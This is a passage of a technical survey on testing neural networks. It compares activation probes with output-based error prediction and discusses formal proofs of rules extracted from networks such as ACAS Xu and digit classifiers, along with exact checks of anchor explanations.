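| DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | not tested | not tested | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | unclear | 0.69 | 0.69 |

After the correction, DeepInfer does no better than guessing on tabular data. SelfChecker's image result doesn't have this problem, but its tabular results imply 538 wrong answers for each of the 12 networks trained on bank data. Those networks' accuracy ranged from 49% to 82%, and 538 errors fits only the two least accurate.

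The image results are the most relevant to detectors. SelfChecker caught 64% of the errors and raised false alarms on 2.6% of the correct answers, so 86% of its alarms were justified. Prophecy caught only about 10% of the errors at first, because the classifier made few mistakes on its training images and the trees had few examples of failure. When trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Prophecy caught 73% of the errors, and about half of its alarms were justified. Activations can therefore predict errors on new images, at least for a classifier that had 40,000 training images and got one test image in five wrong.

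Even so, this doesn't show that a tester needs the activations, because Pinconschi and colleagues compared only white-box tools. They left out the simplest alternative, distrusting low-confidence answers, because earlier studies had found confidence scores unreliable.

### Activations against outputs in language models

Researchers have recently made that comparison on language models. They train a probe, usually a weighted sum of many activations, to predict whether the model's answer will be right, then compare its predictions with ones that use only the output. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

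How much a probe adds depends largely on how good the output-based prediction is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a score of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, against 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. The probe works on new tasks, but prompt length is a weak baseline, and a tester would also have other information, such as the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced.

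The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts how sensitive a language model is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, which overlaps with how difficult the problems are. Its AUROC was about 0.76, well above the 0.668 from asking the model twice and comparing its answers, and the 0.599 from a classifier that read the model's written reasoning. The strongest baseline was a classifier trained on the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words. It reached 0.727.

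The probe's remaining lead of 0.033 could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.141 on 135 families of problems. Adding activations to a combination of the other signals raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain just includes zero. Activations may add a small benefit, but most of the probe's apparent advantage disappeared once the output-based method also had training data. *Confidence Without Cause* recommends this comparison as the standard test of whether activations are worth the access they require.

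Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, are closer to the detector problem. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision-language model. Language-based errors come from patterns in text, as when a model mentions a fork because it has just described a plate. Image-sensitive errors depend on the picture.

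The study measures performance with AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. For language-based errors, every white-box method beat every black-box method, by 0.12 to 0.24. For image-sensitive errors, the best black-box method matched the best white-box method and beat some of the other white-box methods by up to 0.11. For language-based errors, a word's position in the answer was sometimes a better predictor than the black-box methods, so part of the white-box advantage may come from information that is available without access to the model.

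An object detector such as SqueezeDet produces no text, so its errors should resemble the image-sensitive kind. If the result holds for detectors, SqueezeDet's activations would add little to what a tester can learn from its boxes and confidence scores. However, this is an analogy between very different networks, and other results for vision-language models are more mixed. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat output confidence in 7 of 12 combinations of model and task. If the two methods were equally good, probes would win at least 7 of 12 about 39% of the time, but some of the gains on LLaVA were large.

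Probes can also fail when the prompt changes. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia questions. The probes also predicted whether models would answer correctly on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than black-box methods and the models' stated confidence. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) kept to trivia questions and only shortened the instructions in the prompt, and its standard probes lost an average of 11.1 points of AUROC over six datasets. This suggests that the probes had partly learned the style of the prompt.

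## What can be proved about an extracted rule, and what can only be tested

If a rule about a network holds on all 500 test images that meet its condition, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of such images. More images would lower that limit but never bring it to zero. A solver that has the network's weights can sometimes prove that the rule has no exceptions. Gopinath and colleagues call this the key difference between their input properties and anchors, which come from the network's behaviour alone.

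However, such proofs apply only to rules about a network's output. Whether a detection is correct can't be proved from the weights alone, because it also depends on what was in front of the camera.

### Searching for a counterexample

To prove that a decision pattern σ guarantees an output property *P*, the solver looks for an input that breaks the rule, which means an *X* for which

σ(*X*) ∧ ¬*P*(*F*(*X*))

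is true (¬ means "not"). If the solver finds one, the rule is false. If it shows that none exists, the rule is proved. If it runs out of time, the question stays open.

The search is possible because a ReLU network is linear once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, and computers solve linear inequalities quickly. The solver can therefore divide the problem into cases and look for a solution in each.

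Gopinath and colleagues' two-input example network is small enough to do this by hand. The pattern {*N*<sub>1,2</sub> off} fits all five data points for class 1. A counterexample would need *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0, so that *N*<sub>1,2</sub> is off, and *y*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *y*<sub>2</sub>, so that class 1 doesn't win. If *N*<sub>1,1</sub> is on, there is no counterexample, because *y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is positive. If *N*<sub>1,1</sub> is off, both scores are zero, so any input with *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0 breaks the rule, including the earlier exception, (−1, 0).

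When a rule fails, Gopinath and colleagues narrow it and try again. They take the known inputs that satisfy the pattern, find the other neurons in the layer that have the same state for all of them, and add those states to the pattern. In the example, the known inputs are (0, −1) and (1, −1). *N*<sub>1,1</sub> is on for both, so the pattern becomes {*N*<sub>1,1</sub> on, *N*<sub>1,2</sub> off}. Only the first case remains, and the proof succeeds. The narrower pattern excludes the counterexample and still covers all the known inputs.

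If the narrower pattern fails too, they fix every neuron in the layer to its state for one known input. This can exclude most of the inputs the pattern used to cover. If that also fails, they discard the pattern.

### Proofs for a collision-avoidance network

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a system that warns drones of possible collisions. It uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to choose one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They analysed one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Those 300 neurons have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations of states, so a solver has to eliminate most of them without examining each one.

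A decision tree produced a pattern in the fifth layer that covered 109,417 of the 384,221 known inputs and predicted "clear of conflict" for all of them. Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, proved a narrower version within five minutes, after two refinements. The version the researchers used in their next proof fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so it may cover fewer than 109,417 inputs.

That next proof concerned a safety property: if the other aircraft is at least 36,000 feet away, and the angles and speeds are within certain limits, the advice should be "clear of conflict". Checking this directly took Reluplex 31 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues used the pattern σ as a stepping stone between the conditions *A* and the advice *B*:

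if *A* ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ *B*, then *A* ⇒ *B*.

The first half of the proof took two minutes, because it involves only the network up to the fifth layer, and the second half took five. Even with the additional four and a half minutes spent learning patterns for all six layers, the method saved time. The second half can also be reused in proofs of other properties that end in the same advice.

The pattern was less helpful for two larger properties. It covered 5,276 of the 7,618 known inputs in one region and 256 of the 441 in the other, so the researchers had to divide each region into pieces and check them in parallel. The first property took just over three hours, while a direct check had not finished after 12 hours. The second took about an hour and a half, compared with five hours for a direct check. The parallel jobs used more computing power than a single direct check, so the real saving was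 smaller than these times imply.

Solvers have become much faster since then. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tool needed less than three seconds for many of the ACAS Xu problems. Stepping stones may no longer be worth using for a network of this size, though they could still help with larger ones.

A solver can also turn a pattern into a rule that people can read. Gopinath and colleagues took one input and dropped its values one at a time, keeping only those needed to guarantee the pattern. In one case, the other aircraft was 48,608 feet away, directly behind the drone and flying in nearly the opposite direction. With these values fixed, neither aircraft's speed mattered. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them.

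This worked because ACAS Xu's inputs are quantities with names. For a camera detector, the same procedure would produce a list of pixels.

### Proofs for an image classifier

In the 2025 version of their tool, Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues proved rules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, the tool takes the rule that covers the most training images. It then records the smallest and largest values of each pixel, and of each neuron in the rule's layer, across those images. These limits define a box, and the proof covers only inputs inside it. A new image that satisfies the rule but has one pixel brighter than in any of those training images is outside the proof. The box also contains many images that look nothing like digits, because each pixel can vary independently.

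For a rule about the digit 5, the solver checks, for each of the other nine digits, whether the box contains an image for which that digit scores higher than 5. If no such image exists for any of them, the network must classify every image in the box as 5. Otherwise, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of a single image and, if that also fails, fixes the image itself. This last step always succeeds, but it only confirms the network's output for one known image.

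The rule for 5 passed at the first attempt, in 15 seconds. It was an easy case because its conditions are limits on the ten digit scores themselves. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits eight of the other nine scores to less than that, so the score for 5 is higher than those eight by definition. The solver only had to prove that it is also higher than the score for 9, which the rule limits to 2,664.

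The rule for 2 was harder to prove because it uses the on/off states of neurons in the layer before, so the solver had to work through the network's last step. In 20 minutes it ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. This gives a partial guarantee that, inside the box, the network never answers 4 to 9, though it might answer 0, 1 or 3 instead of 2.

### Why some checks take so long

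*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so faster solvers can't remove the difficulty altogether. A false rule therefore always has a short refutation. Given the on/off state of every neuron for some counterexample, a computer can quickly confirm that such an input exists by solving linear inequalities. No known method gives a short proof for every true rule.

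Wurm shows how hard the problem is by turning a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula. The rule "every input between 0 and 1 gives an output below 1" is then true exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking every possible rule would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula has a solution, which is a classic hard problem in computer science. This is a worst-case result, so a solver can still be fast on a particular network, as with ACAS Xu.

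Wurm also considers sets of rules. It is at least as hard to decide whether the rules in a set contradict each other, or whether they determine the output for every input. A finite set of if-then rules with linear conditions cannot determine a ReLU network's exact numerical output everywhere unless that output is constant, because one can always change the network slightly inside some small region without breaking any of the rules. Rules about which class the network predicts don't have this limit, because a ReLU network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides.

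### How often anchors fail an exact check

Exact methods can also test rules extracted by a black-box method. A tester who has the model's internals can use a solver to look for exceptions that the anchor algorithm's samples missed.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to check and repair anchors for boosted trees, a model that adds up the scores of many small decision trees. In one example, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor is "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad also fits this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

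The table gives the share of anchors for which the solver found at least one counterexample.

| Prediction task | Cases explained | Anchors with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% |
| Loans | 4,414 | 3.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 99.4% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 778 | 84.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% |

Despite these figures, the anchors may still have met their target of 95% precision. An anchor allows some exceptions, but the solver rejects a rule if it finds even one, so a rule with 99% precision would fail. The solver can also use any combination of feature values, however unlikely. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge to exclude some of the impossible combinations, but most of the datasets still had some anchors that failed.

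A rule without exceptions also needs more conditions. On the German credit dataset, the anchors averaged 2.2 conditions and the solver's corrected rules averaged 9.0. An engineer who can tolerate a few exceptions may reasonably prefer the shorter rule.

A fairer test is to measure an anchor's precision by counting inputs. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues do this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for neural networks whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1. Such a network can be written as a logical formula, and a program can then estimate how many inputs satisfy an anchor and how many of those get the same prediction as the input being explained. They found that the anchors were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. But when they counted over the whole input space, they gave every combination of values equal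 weight, whereas the anchor algorithm samples values as they occur in the data. This difference may explain some of the inaccuracy.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked 100 anchors on each of three image datasets. An anchor here is a set of pixels. It passes if the network's answer can't change while those pixels stay fixed and all the others vary within set limits.

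| Images | Anchors that pass | Time per anchor | Time per proved explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 0.56 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 3% | 1.17 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 17% | 0.14 s | 10,235 s |

Here too, a single exception is enough to fail the test. The proved explanations pass by construction, but computing one for a traffic sign takes nearly three hours on average, even though this is less than half the time the standard method takes. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output is a range instead of a single number. If a set of pixels is enough to fix the smaller network's answer, it is also enough to fix the original's. If it is not enough for the smaller network, they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

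The proved explanations are also hard to read. For the digits, they still contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average after 100 seconds.

Most of these checks come from researchers who develop exact methods as an alternative to anchors, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the results to argue for exact methods. The counterexamples are real, but a test that allows no exceptions favours exact methods.

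### An output is not a correct detection

Prophecy learned its rule for the digit 5 from images that the network had classified correctly, so its target was "the network answers 5, and the image shows a 5". The solver proved only the first part, that the network answers 5 for every image in the box. It couldn't prove the second part because nobody has labelled all the possible images in the box. If one of them is a sloppy 6, the network will misclassify it as a 5. The evidence that the rule picks out correct answers is a test result, 100% precision on held-out images.

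In Kim and colleagues' label *e*(*h*(*g*(*f*))), the weights describe only the detector *h*. To prove that every car more than 11 metres away leads to a correct detection, a solver would also need a formula for the simulator *g*, in their experiment the graphics of Grand Theft Auto V. Narodytska and colleagues point out that a formula for the valid inputs may not exist for images. The proof would also have to cover every place where the game might put an unrecorded pedestrian.

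A tester can prove one kind of correctness without a model of the scene. Changing the pixels of a labelled image of a car by 1% doesn't move the car, so the true boxes stay the same. If the tester proves that the detector's boxes also stay the same, then a correct detection remains correct. But this proof covers only a tiny region around one image, and moving the car back by a metre changes the pixels far more than that.

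To prove more, the tester could replace the game with a simplified camera model, such as a small network that draws an image from the scene features. The solver could then treat the camera model and the detector as one network and check a rule about distance directly. The proof would hold for the images this model draws, but the tester would still need to test whether they resemble real images closely enough.

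Even if a solver were fast enough for a network like SqueezeDet, rules about correct detections would still depend partly on tests. This weakens the argument for white-box access in this setting, because a carmaker wants to know when the boxes are right, and a solver could prove only which neuron states lead to which boxes.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Rule extraction has long had a similar problem with fidelity to the network. A proved rule matches the network everywhere in the region it covers, including where the network is wrong.

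In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) predicts medical insurance costs and measures accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. A neural network scored 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained without the network scored 0.78. He then trained a second linear model to imitate the network. It matched the network's predictions with an *R*² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 on the actual costs, worse than the first linear model.

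That gap is surprisingly large. If both linear models were least-squares fits and all the scores came from the same data, adding a simple linear correction to the network would have raised its score from 0.87 to about 0.98. This suggests that the network was poorly trained or that the scores aren't fully comparable. But Eshbaugh also found a mismatch between fidelity and accuracy on house prices. Although the imitation was about equally faithful to the network for middle-income and high-income areas, with an *R*² of about 0.65, it predicted prices less accurately than the network in middle-income areas and more accurately in high-income areas, which were not in the training data.

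Kim and colleagues estimated their anchors from samples, and they ran the search on a random forest instead of the detector. Exact methods can prove rules about such forests, and *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) reports that these methods are faster than the anchor search. Kim and colleagues could therefore have replaced their sampled rules with proved ones with little extra effort. But the proofs would have applied only to the forest, so the rules would still have needed the same tests on new images.
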